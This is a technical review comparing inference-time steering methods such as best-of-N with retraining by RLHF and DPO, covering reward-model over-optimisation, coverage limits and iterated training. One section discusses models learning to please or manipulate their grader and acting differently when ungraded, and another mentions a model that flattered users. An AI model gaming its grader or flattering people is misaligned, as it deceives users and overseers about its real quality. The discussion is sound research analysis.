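Averaging q over many prompts can be misleading. Suppose q is 50% on half the prompts and 0.01% on the rest. Best-of-16 then succeeds on only about half the prompts, although the average q of 25% would suggest that it almost always succeeds. Steering often improves quickly over the first few drafts and then levels off, because the remaining failures are on prompts where the base model hardly ever gives a good answer.

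*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* shows this limitation in its safety tests. With 20 drafts and no penalty for harm, a Llama model's answers had an average harm score of −3.5, where lower is safer. A penalty weight λ of 0.6 was enough to meet a limit of −4 on this average, but a limit of −4.5 needed a weight of 17, at which the scorer almost ignores helpfulness. No weight could meet a limit of −5, because even the safest drafts averaged above −5.

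### A limit that more drafts do not remove

The scorer must also recognise the good draft. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a lower bound on how much an imperfect scorer can cost. They compare the steered answers with those of some better model m, which could be a retrained one, and measure coverage by

C = the average of m(y|x) / p(y|x) over the answers that m gives.

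If m always gives the same answer, and the base model p gives it with probability q, then C = 1/q. In the three-answer example, the coefficient is 3.3 for a model that always answers B and 10 for one that always answers C, so a high coefficient means poor coverage.

Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error over the base model's answers. Take any coefficient C from 16 up to the largest that the base model allows, and any method that works by sampling from the base model and scoring the samples. Huang and colleagues prove that there is a case with coverage no worse than C in which the method's average true reward falls short of m's by at least

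¼ · √(C · ε²).

If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the typical error is 0.1 (ε² = 0.01), the shortfall is at least 0.1 for C = 16 and at least 0.25 for C = 100.

The bound arises because the average error can be small even when the reward model is badly wrong about a rare answer. If the base model gives an answer 1% of the time, the reward model's score for it can be off by a full point and add only 0.01 to ε². A high score for that answer may mean that the answer is excellent or that the score is wrong, and sampling more answers doesn't show which.

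This means that no selection rule can be guaranteed to match a much better model using an imperfect scorer, however many drafts it draws. It doesn't show that a particular reward model makes its mistakes on the answers that matter. It also doesn't favour retraining in itself, because RLHF with the same fixed reward model should lack the same information. A developer can supply that information by collecting new comparisons of the updated model's answers or by bringing in good answers from elsewhere.

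Whether best-of-N does as well as the bound allows depends on how one measures success. Huang and colleagues find that it does if N is well chosen and m never makes any answer vastly more probable than p does. They also find that it falls short under weaker conditions, and that too large an N leads to over-optimisation. Sriraman and Block (2026), of whom Block is also an author of the Huang paper, object to Huang and colleagues' measures in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, because doubling every score changes the squared error but not which draft best-of-N picks. They instead measure a reward model's error by how often the model picks the wrong answer from a pair, and a method's success by its win rate against the base model. They prove that well-tuned best-of-N is optimal by these measures.

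However, a win rate doesn't measure how much better or worse an answer is, so a dangerous answer and a slightly clumsy one each count as one loss. For safety objectives, the average reward may be more useful.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that when preferences can be circular, the unavoidable loss grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient C instead of its square root. Raising C from 16 to 64 quadruples the loss in their bound but only doubles it in the bound above. They accept that fine-tuning "remains necessary" when the base model gives good answers negligible probability.

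### Direct comparisons

The safety tests above also compared steering with retraining on the same dataset, BeaverTails. They used Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B after basic instruction training. One retraining method, Safe-RLHF, uses reinforcement learning to make the model as helpful as possible within a limit on harm. Another, SafeDPO, trains the model toward the same goal directly from comparisons. The steering method was best-of-20, with scorers trained on BeaverTails.

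On 1,024 test prompts for the Llama model, Safe-RLHF gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. Two separate 7-billion-parameter judges rated best-of-20 as more helpful than SafeDPO and roughly as harmless. When GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, Safe-RLHF still came first, and best-of-20 scored about the same as SafeDPO. The 7-billion-parameter judges rated all the token-level guides, including ARGS, as less helpful than the unsteered model.

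Hosseini and colleagues found a smaller gap. They steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with Best-of-Nash and compared its summaries with reference summaries, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge. The win rate rose from 62.9% with one draft to 73.5% with 64, close to that of the same model trained with DPO. The comparison used only 100 prompts, so the margin of error is several points.

The choice of task also favored steering. Hosseini and colleagues compared it with DPO only on summaries, because the DPO model had trained on their other two datasets and they considered a comparison there unfair. But a developer with a new objective would retrain on data for that objective, so the two excluded datasets would have been a better test of retraining. Steering raised the win rate on those datasets from 44.1% to 68.8% and from 23.9% to 48.8%, but how much DPO would have gained is unknown.

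In *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) improved on DPO by steering a model already trained with it. At each step, their method picks the token whose probability DPO raised by the largest factor, considering only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the DPO model's first choice. Suppose DPO changed the probability of "Sure" from 0.80 to 0.60, of "Sorry" from 0.15 to 0.35, and of a stray symbol from 0.001 to 0.04. Ordinary greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token, would pick "Sure". The symbol's probability rose by the largest factor, but it is below the cut-off of 0.06, so alignment-aware decoding picks "Sorry". The method is decoding-time realignment at unlimited strength, with a filter to keep the text coherent.

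On the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models, a GPT-4-turbo judge preferred the method's answers to ordinary greedy answers from the same DPO models 71.5% and 75.2% of the time. People preferred them 58.7% of the time in a smaller test with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Like other forms of realignment, the method runs two models for every token and needs a new training run for each new objective, so it doesn't replace retraining. Berdoz and colleagues report mixed results with models trained by PPO.

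### Why the results differ

The number of drafts explains some of the disagreement. Best-of-20 fell short of Safe-RLHF, and Bhatnagar's best-of-16 fell short of a retrained image model, but Hosseini and colleagues came close to DPO with 64 drafts. In the summarisation test by Amini and colleagues, best-of-100 beat every trained model. Although the tasks differ, one would expect this pattern if the wanted answers were uncommon but not extremely rare.

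Results also depend on the base model. Hosseini and colleagues tried the same steering on three models, and the smallest, a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, did clearly worse than the others. The retrained model used for comparison can also be weak. In their main tests, Berdoz and colleagues trained DPO on only a tenth of the available comparisons to simulate a shortage of data. On one dataset, this raised a Llama model's average reward only from 0.58 to 0.68, which left plenty of room for steering to add more.

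Changing the judge can make an effect disappear. In the Llama safety test, the 7-billion-parameter judges rated best-of-20 outputs highly harmful without a safety penalty and much safer with one, while GPT-4o-mini rated the two almost the same. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the other judges, so it may have been rating general quality both times.

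A comparison also favours best-of-N if the same scorer picks the drafts and grades them. Berdoz and colleagues deliberately gave best-of-N this advantage in one test. Best-of-N caught up with their method at four drafts on one dataset but was still behind at 50 drafts on two others. The safety tests and those by Hosseini and colleagues used separate judges, which makes their results for best-of-N easier to trust.

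### Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model

All this assumes that retraining can reach answers that sampling can't. Researchers have disputed this since 2025, mostly using mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. Reinforcement learning with such a checker is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. This is in effect the success rate of best-of-k with a perfect scorer.

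In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) sampled hundreds of attempts at each of 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The base models were Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, before any instruction training. The table gives pass@k in per cent.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, base | 10.3 | 20.8 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
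| 4B, after reinforcement learning | 19.8 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| 8B, base | 19.8 | 27.3 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 68.3 |
| 8B, after reinforcement learning | 28.3 | 42.6 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 66.8 |

The smaller base model needed roughly four times as many attempts to match its trained version. It solved about as many problems in four attempts as the trained model did in one, and about as many in 16 as the trained model did in four. By 256 attempts, the trained model no longer had an advantage. Yue and colleagues reported the same pattern in 2025 and concluded that training mainly makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce.

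That conclusion needs some caution. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so some successes over 256 attempts are probably lucky guesses, and the base model's more varied final answers give it more chances to guess correctly. Developers also rarely have a perfect checker for a new problem. Without one, they might take the most common of 16 answers. The 4-billion-parameter base model solved 16.7% of the problems this way, while the trained model solved 19.3% with a single attempt in the same run.

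*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before a short period of reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Its single attempts succeeded 23.5% of the time on average, so the problems were not especially hard for it. The paper finds that short training mostly teaches useful formats and habits, while longer training can also bring modest gains in reasoning if the model has room to improve.

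*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning is most limited on the hardest problems, because a model must sample an answer before it can learn from it. If q, the chance that a sampled answer is correct, is 0.01% and training draws eight answers, the chance of at least one correct answer is 0.08%. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* cites a formal result that algorithms of this kind make no progress if the base model can't produce any correct answers.

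The formal result is less restrictive than it sounds, because a language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability and would eventually solve every problem with unlimited ordinary sampling. In practice, training needs to raise q from a useless level to a useful one. It may be able to do this because all prompts share the same weights. Training on problems that the model sometimes solves can improve its chances on harder ones, which is the idea behind a curriculum. With best-of-N, by contrast, success on one prompt does not improve the chances on another.

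Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, argue that training extends what agents can do when they use tools. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 questions that require searching a set of documents. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained model solved 81 and the base model 77. The trained model solved five questions that the base model didn't, and missed one that the base model solved.

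That is weak support for such a strong claim, because chance alone would split six questions at least as unevenly as five to one about 22% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems not covered in training, the same two models each solved three that the other missed. The authors also find that training mostly shifts probability among strategies the base model already had.

Training a model on answers from outside it is a clearer way to extend the range of problems it can solve. The survey reports that distillation from a stronger teacher raises pass@k. But training on a few examples can also do harm. After Zhai and colleagues trained the same Qwen model to imitate 200 expert searches, it solved 73 of the two-step questions, four fewer than before.

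### Sharpening the base model without a reward

If reinforcement learning mostly makes good existing answers more probable, sampling might do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, draw answers from the power distribution, obtained by raising the base model's probability for each whole answer to a power α and rescaling. In the three-answer example, α = 4 changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.94, 0.06 and less than 0.001. Their program repeatedly proposes changes to an answer and tends to keep those that make the whole answer more probable. With one answer per reasoning problem, they report results on par with reinforcement learning and sometimes better.

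Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce this on harder problems. On MATH-500, which is easier than AIME, power sampling raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.5 points across three models, which was 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. It gave no consistent gain on AIME, where the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

The sampler may be part of the problem, since it only approximates the power distribution. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) avoided this by training a model to match the distribution directly, but the gains were still noisy and depended on the model and task. They conclude that when power sampling works, it does so by picking out answers that are already likely under the base model.

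Other results are more encouraging. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports a version with less than a tenth of the delay and takes its results as evidence that the base model already has most of the reasoning ability credited to reinforcement learning. In *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), choosing among 16 candidate answers added 12.4 points to an untrained model's score. After training on the sharpened distribution, the model kept 11.6 of those points while generating only one answer.

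Sharpening is of little use when the objective changes. It is the same as tilting the base model with its own log-probability as the reward, so it uses no information about what the developer now wants. In the three-answer example, it favours A, the worst answer under both the old and new rewards. Sharpening can help in mathematics because the most probable answer is often correct, but a developer usually changes an objective because the model's most probable answers are no longer good enough.

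### Borrowing a few tokens from a trained model

Zhang and colleagues came much closer to the trained model by using it to guide the base model. Their program samples from the base model but uses the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differ. They differed at about 4% of tokens, and these substitutions recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning on AIME. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% by itself.

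The base model's uncertainty is a good indicator of where training changes its predictions, but Zhang and colleagues needed the trained model to choose the right token at those places. Simple rules were not enough. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but rules that forced the base model to do the same cut its accuracy from 10% to below 5%.

The mixture also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts, the 4-billion-parameter version solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. A developer that plans to keep drawing many drafts could therefore benefit from using the base model even after retraining, but would have to run both models for every token.

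A developer can estimate q before choosing a method by generating a few hundred drafts for each prompt in a sample and having people check them. If 300 drafts for a prompt contain no acceptable answer, q is probably below 1%. Best-of-16 would then have an acceptable draft to choose at most 15% of the time, and reinforcement learning with eight samples per prompt would have one to reward at most 8% of the time. For such prompts, writing examples of the wanted answer or getting them from a stronger model is probably a better use of effort than either method.

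## What happens when the reward model is wrong

A new objective often requires a new reward model, and the developer doesn't yet know where it fails. In April 2025, a version of GPT-4o flattered users after OpenAI trained it partly on a new reward signal, users' thumbs-up ratings. Optimising a model for a flawed score usually improves its answers at first, but past some point the answers get worse while the score keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation. Steering and retraining can both cause it, but they differ in how easily a developer can optimise too far and how hard the damage is to undo.

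### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They could not afford enough human judgments, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90% of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models against each proxy, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score.

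Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. Measured from the base model's average, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-N: gold score = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b·log d)

Gao and colleagues fitted a and b separately for each method. Roughly, a measures how fast the gold score climbs at first, and b measures how fast errors in the proxy cancel the gain. Larger proxies had a smaller b. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

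If a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-N, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 drafts. At 60,000 drafts, the divergence is only 10 nats and the score is still 0.66. For reinforcement learning, the second formula implies that the score falls 39% from its peak when d reaches twice its best value, and that the whole gain is gone at 2.7 times that value.

Best-of-N covers this distance much more slowly than reinforcement learning. Its divergence grows with the logarithm of N. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew in proportion to the steps. In the example, a developer using best-of-N would have to go from 150 drafts to 60,000 to lose a third of the gain, while one using reinforcement learning could lose slightly more than that by training for twice as long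 as it should.

Steering with best-of-N is mainly harder to overdo, which doesn't mean it gets more out of a flawed reward model. When Gao and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning at the same proxy score instead of the same divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the base model. It only had the effect of stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

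Random errors alone cannot explain the fall in true reward. Suppose that the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing answers with a high proxy score then selects equally for quality and for noise, so each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true reward on average, and the true reward keeps rising. For it to fall, the reward model has to be less accurate on unusual answers than on ordinary ones. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps.

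DPO has the same problem even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Correcting the training objective for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

The 2022 experiments leave out annotator error. The gold model's scores were correct by definition, but real annotators sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to do what they want. Over-optimisation against human judgments could therefore start earlier than these curves suggest.

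### How much a new reward model can support

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies in the 2022 experiments did hardly better than chance. More comparisons helped, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They model the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K nats, the gain in true reward is at most

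σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The formula combines two limits on improvement. The first comes from K, because a model that stays close to the base model can't improve much. The second comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of n normal draws lies roughly √(2·log n) standard deviations above the mean. Once K exceeds the logarithm in the formula, moving further from the base model adds no true reward and risks over-optimisation.

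Suppose that p is 1%. With 600 comparisons, the second ceiling applies from 2.6 nats, or about 34 drafts, and the gain is at most 2.3 standard deviations. With 300,000 comparisons, it applies from 8.7 nats, or about 16,000 drafts, and the limit is 4.2 standard deviations. Five hundred times as much data doesn't even double the possible gain. (The value of p is hard to measure, so these figures only show the shape of the relationship.)

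Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 drafts. With the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and log M itself explained 99.0%, so the steeply diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. They got similar results when they reweighted stored answers by the exponential of the reward, but they did not train a model against the proxies.

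A developer with a new objective therefore has reason to start with a small N or β and increase it as comparisons accumulate. Steering suits this well because each increase only requires changing a setting. A developer that retrains needs another run, or at least a stored checkpoint, for each strength it wants to try.

### Finding the best number of drafts

The developer still has to find where the true reward peaks. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) replace each proxy score with its percentile u among the base model's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under best-of-N, the percentile of the selected answer has density N·u^(N−1). Raising N slightly moves probability from answers below u = exp(−1/N) to answers above it. At N = 16, the dividing line is the 94th percentile. A further increase therefore helps only if the answers above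 that line have a higher true reward, on a suitably weighted average, than those below it.

Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that, as N grows, the average true reward either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. A developer that has found a peak would therefore know that there isn't a better one at a larger N.

The theorem is too broad as stated, because it covers any bounded true reward. Suppose that answers between the 90th and 99th percentiles of the reward model's scores, and those above the 99.9th, have a true reward of 1, and all others have 0. The average true reward of the selected answer is 0.09 with one draft, 0.73 with 26, 0.30 with 255 and 0.99 with 5,000, so it has two turning points. The theorem holds if the true reward, plotted against the percentile, itself has at most one turning point. That seems plausible for a reward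 model that judges ordinary answers well and extreme ones badly, but a developer can't assume it holds for a new reward model.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the turning point from a set of answers that have both a proxy score and a true score:

1. Convert the proxy scores to percentiles.
2. Write the slope of the average true reward as a function of N.
3. Solve numerically for the N at which the slope is zero, and round it.

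Soft best-of-N picks a draft at random with probability proportional to exp(β·r). For this method, HedgeTune keeps N fixed and searches for the best β. At that value, the true reward and the proxy percentile are uncorrelated among the returned answers, so favouring high scores more strongly would gain nothing.

In the first test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy correct except at the top of its range, where a higher score meant a worse answer. With the top 5% of answers affected, soft best-of-N with the best β achieved about 10% higher true reward than ordinary best-of-N, starting from about 50 drafts. They then trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. A suitable N or β again avoided the decline in true reward. For a reward model that conflicted with the true reward throughout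 its range, the best β was zero, which means not steering at all.

HedgeTune's main drawback is that it needs true scores for calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a stronger model that would be too expensive to run on every answer. Each reward model needs calibrating only once, but a developer has to repeat the calibration every time its objective changes.

### Limiting the influence of a high score

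More drafts do harm because a reward model with a small average squared error ε² can still be badly wrong about rare answers. If an answer has base probability 1/N, its score can be too high by as much as ε·√N. If ε is 0.05, the excess could be 0.2 at N = 16 and 0.5 at N = 100. Such an answer appears among N drafts more than half the time, and best-of-N then returns it.

Huang and colleagues prove that the loss from best-of-N has two parts. One shrinks roughly as 1/N, because more drafts make a good answer more likely to appear. The other can grow as ε·√N, where ε is the reward model's error. Best-of-N has only one setting, N, to control both, so a developer that has the compute for more drafts may have to leave some of it unused.

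Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. It aims at the distribution

t(y|x) = p(y|x) · max( 0, β·(r(x,y) − c) ),

where the program chooses c so that the probabilities add up to one. An answer's probability now rises in a straight line with its score instead of exponentially. In the three-answer example with the old reward, A, B and C score 0, 1 and 2. At β = 4, the exponential tilt gives C a probability of 0.95, while the linear rule gives it 0.55 and B the remaining 0.45. If C's high score is a mistake, the linear rule does much less damage. If the score is right, it gives up part of the gain.

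The procedure takes four steps:

1. Draw N answers from the base model and score them.
2. Find the c that makes the average weight, max(0, β·(r − c)), equal to one.
3. Go through the drafts, accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight.
4. Return the first accepted draft, or a fresh one if none is accepted.

Increasing the number of drafts, N, only brings the output closer to t, which does not depend on N. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 20, no answer can become more than 21 times as probable as it was in the base model, whereas the exponential tilt can multiply a probability by hundreds of millions. The bound also keeps the number of drafts needed manageable. Huang and colleagues prove that with the right β, the loss is within a constant factor of the lowest that any sampling method can achieve. The right β depends on the reward model's error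 and the base model's coverage. Developers usually know neither, so they have to tune β on test prompts.

The researchers compared the methods using 8,192 drafts from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. On school mathematics, with the smallest of four reward models, best-of-N was 5.6% less accurate than the base model, while the pessimistic method was 0.9% more accurate. With the largest reward model, best-of-N improved accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences on other tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because the researchers reported its results at the best β but did not choose the best N for best-of-N.

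Pessimism wastes a good reward model, and Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, try to set the degree of caution separately for each prompt. They weight each draft by

( 1 + (τ − 1)·β·r )^(1/(τ − 1)),

with τ between 1 and 2. As τ approaches 1 this becomes exp(β·r), and at τ = 2 it is a straight line. At β = 10, a draft with the maximum score of 1 has 22,000 times the weight of a draft scoring 0 under the exponential rule, 36 times at τ = 1.5 and 11 times at τ = 2.

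The program chooses τ based on how the highest scores for the prompt are spread. If only a few drafts score near the maximum, it uses a τ close to 1, because finding a rare good answer takes strong selection. If many drafts crowd near the maximum, it moves τ towards 2. A prompt with median crowding gets τ = 1.5.

Hsu and colleagues tested this with three base models and four reward models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, using up to 1,024 drafts. As the number of drafts grew, ordinary and soft best-of-N tended to improve and then decline, while InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher true rewards than InferenceTimePessimism without the later decline.

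The adjustment for each prompt needs no true scores, which makes the method attractive for a new objective. Without true scores, however, the program cannot check whether the high scores are correct. Many drafts may score near the maximum simply because the prompt is easy. The estimate is also noisy with fewer than 50 drafts, because it uses only about √N of the scores. A developer who generates 16 drafts, for example, would set τ from only four scores.

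### Combining scorers that make different mistakes

Wang and colleagues take a different approach: they use a small set of labelled examples to decide how far to trust each source of information. They first give the base model its own exponent:

t(y|x) ∝ p(y|x)^α · exp(β·r(x,y))

Raising α above 1, called tempering, gives the base model's probabilities more weight. In the three-answer example with β = 1 and the old reward, raising α from 1 to 2 increases A's probability from 0.28 to 0.53 and lowers C's from 0.34 to 0.11. At α = 0, the base model's probabilities have no effect. The strength β can also be negative, which makes sense if the reward model is wrong more often than chance.

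The same formula extends to any number of models. Each model gives an answer a score s, which is either a reward or the logarithm of the model's probability for that answer. The target distribution is proportional to the exponential of the weighted sum of these scores, which statisticians call a logarithmic opinion pool. Wang and colleagues let the weights be negative or sum to more than one, and call the result a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP. The program samples from it approximately by drawing answers from one of the models and running soft best-of-N on the weighted sum. It subtracts one from that model's weight because the model's probabilities have already influenced which answers were drawn.

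During calibration, the developer draws several answers to each of a few hundred prompts and records whether each is correct. A program then uses these records to adjust the weights step by step, raising the probability of returning a correct answer. This requires no further answers from any model.

Adding scorers helps most if they make different mistakes. In the simplified case that Wang and colleagues analyse, m equally accurate scorers are equivalent to m / (1 + η·(m − 1)) independent scorers, where η is the correlation between any two of them. With a correlation of 0.5, four scorers are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that figure above 2. A developer that trains several reward models on the same comparisons may gain little from combining them.

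The first experiment used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with text and images. The researchers paired LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads both, with an artificial scorer whose accuracy they could set. They calibrated α and β on 200 questions and tested on another 4,041. The model alone answered 63.4% correctly when sampling and 66.1% when always giving its most probable answer. Relying on the scorer alone gave exactly the scorer's accuracy, however low. The calibrated mixture generally did better than either source. As the scorer got worse, the calibration relied more on the model. When the scorer's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, β became negative and the mixture's accuracy rose again, because the scorer helped to rule answers out.

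The second experiment used four small language models and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each model in turn wrote up to 200 drafts per problem, and all four scored them by average log-probability per token. Wang and colleagues again calibrated on 200 problems and tested on the remaining 1,119. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over different numbers of drafts. "Highest pooled score" means returning the draft with the largest weighted sum instead of sampling.

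| Model that writes the drafts | Single draft | Best best-of-N baseline | SLOP, sampling | SLOP, highest pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

Best-of-N with a well-chosen scorer achieved most of Gemma-3-1B's rise from 43.7% to 60.1%. It fell short by 0.7 points, which is less than the reported error of 1.3 points. Returning the response with the highest pooled score gave a clearer advantage. Calibration mattered, since equal weights reached only 55.5%.

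The calibrated weights also show that the improvement came mainly from Phi-3.5-mini. When Gemma-3-1B wrote the answers, Phi-3.5-mini had a weight of 34, the next model 10, and the other two much less. Phi-3.5-mini answers 81.5% of the problems correctly by itself, so a developer that could run it would do better to let it write the answers. When it did write them, the pool did no better than best-of-N.

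Wang and colleagues motivate their method partly by the need to adapt as objectives change, but each of their experiments calibrates once for one fixed goal. For a new objective, the developer would need new labels. In mathematics, a program can produce them by comparing every draft with the known answer, but for a rule about tone or safety, someone would have to judge the drafts. Twenty drafts for each of 200 prompts would take 4,000 judgments, more than the minimum for a useful reward model in the 2022 experiments.

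### Repeating RLHF with fresh comparisons

Developers who retrain usually deal with a flawed reward model by collecting comparisons of the latest model's answers, fitting a new reward model and training again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that covering the same total distance d in k rounds instead of one, with each round continuing from the last, would raise the final gold score by b·d·log k. A second round adds 0.69·b·d, a third 0.41·b·d and a fourth 0.29·b·d.

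In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds. They trained a 410-million-parameter model against reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the preferences. The KL penalty was very weak, so the trained models could move far from the base model. After one round, the gold score fell below the base level once the divergence passed about 200 nats. Best-of-N can't get near that divergence, since even 60,000 drafts give only 10 nats.

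Later rounds largely prevented the collapse. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, and most methods gained little after the third, roughly as expected from the formula. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round.

The starting point of each round made a large difference. Wolf and colleagues compared three:

- Restarting from the base model was the most robust choice. The model carried over no damage from earlier rounds, although it also lost their progress.
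- Continuing from the latest model did worst. Once it had over-optimised in the second round it did not recover, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Its answers had also become less varied, which left reinforcement learning with less to work on.
- Starting from a mixture of earlier weights improved steadily, but it could not rescue the runs that had gone furthest wrong.

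This casts doubt on the 2022 formula's assumption that each round can safely continue from the last. It also weakens the case for low-compute continual updates, which start from the latest model. However, the experiments were small, and the mixture did much better with the larger reward model, so the gap between the strategies may narrow as reward models get larger.

Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample. This finding does not apply when the objective changes, because the gold model's preferences stayed the same in every round, so old comparisons remained correct. The advice to restart from the base model applies much better, because restarting removes the old objective's influence as well as its errors.

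### Learning to please the grader

Retraining might also go wrong in a way that better scores would not fix. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score, and one general way to earn one is to work out what the grader rewards. Gao and colleagues discuss a more deliberate version, in which the language model manipulates the reward model. They thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do this, but that future systems plausibly could. They said their curves might then no longer hold.

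A developer could test for the habit by teaching a model that its grader rewards one thing and its users want another, then checking which it follows. Repeating the test on checkpoints from one training run would show whether the habit grows with training.

More varied training might strengthen the habit, because working out what the grader rewards could raise scores in every environment, while a narrower trick works in only a few. A developer that trains one model against many different graders would then run a higher risk. It is less clear whether training on one objective after another would have the same effect.

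A model that aims for high scores from its grader might be easy to redirect by changing the grader, but it would adapt just as readily to the new grader's mistakes. It might also behave differently when there were signs that its output was not being graded.

Steering doesn't change the weights, so it can't create this habit, but it also doesn't remove the habit from a model that already has it. Most base models in use have already been through reinforcement learning, and a best-of-N scorer can only choose among the answers the model gives.

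### Finding and undoing the damage

The table compares how a developer can find each kind of error and what it can do about it.

| Error | How to find it | Remedy when steering | Remedy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much optimisation of a useful score | Check whether true quality falls while the score rises | Lower N or β | Return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Wrong scores for one kind of answer | Have people review the highest-scoring answers | Correct or replace the scorer | Correct the scorer and retrain from the base model |
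| A score no better than chance, or worse | Compare it with a few hundred labelled answers | Give it a weight of zero, or a negative one | Discard the run |
| A habit of pleasing the grader | Test cases in which the grader and the users want different things | Change the base model | Return to a version from before the habit appeared |

Over-optimisation is easier to detect with best-of-N than with reinforcement learning. Once people have judged a large batch of drafts for each prompt, the developer can use those judgements to calculate the average quality of the selected drafts for every smaller N. To track quality during reinforcement learning, the developer has to save checkpoints, generate new answers from each one and have people judge those too.

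A test of the reward model stays valid longer when the language model's weights are fixed. Best-of-N always chooses among the base model's answers, so a test on those answers remains valid while the prompts stay similar. Training leads the language model to write new kinds of answers, and the reward model's accuracy on the base model's answers may then be a poor guide to its accuracy on the new ones. This is why repeated RLHF needs fresh comparisons in every round.

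With guided decoding, correcting the reward model is not enough, since the developer also has to refit any value function that learned from it.

The speed of steering is also a risk, because an untested reward model can affect every user within minutes. Retraining takes days, which gives the developer time to compare checkpoints and collect human judgments before release. A developer that steers with a new reward model would benefit from a similar delay, or from trying the model on a small share of requests first.

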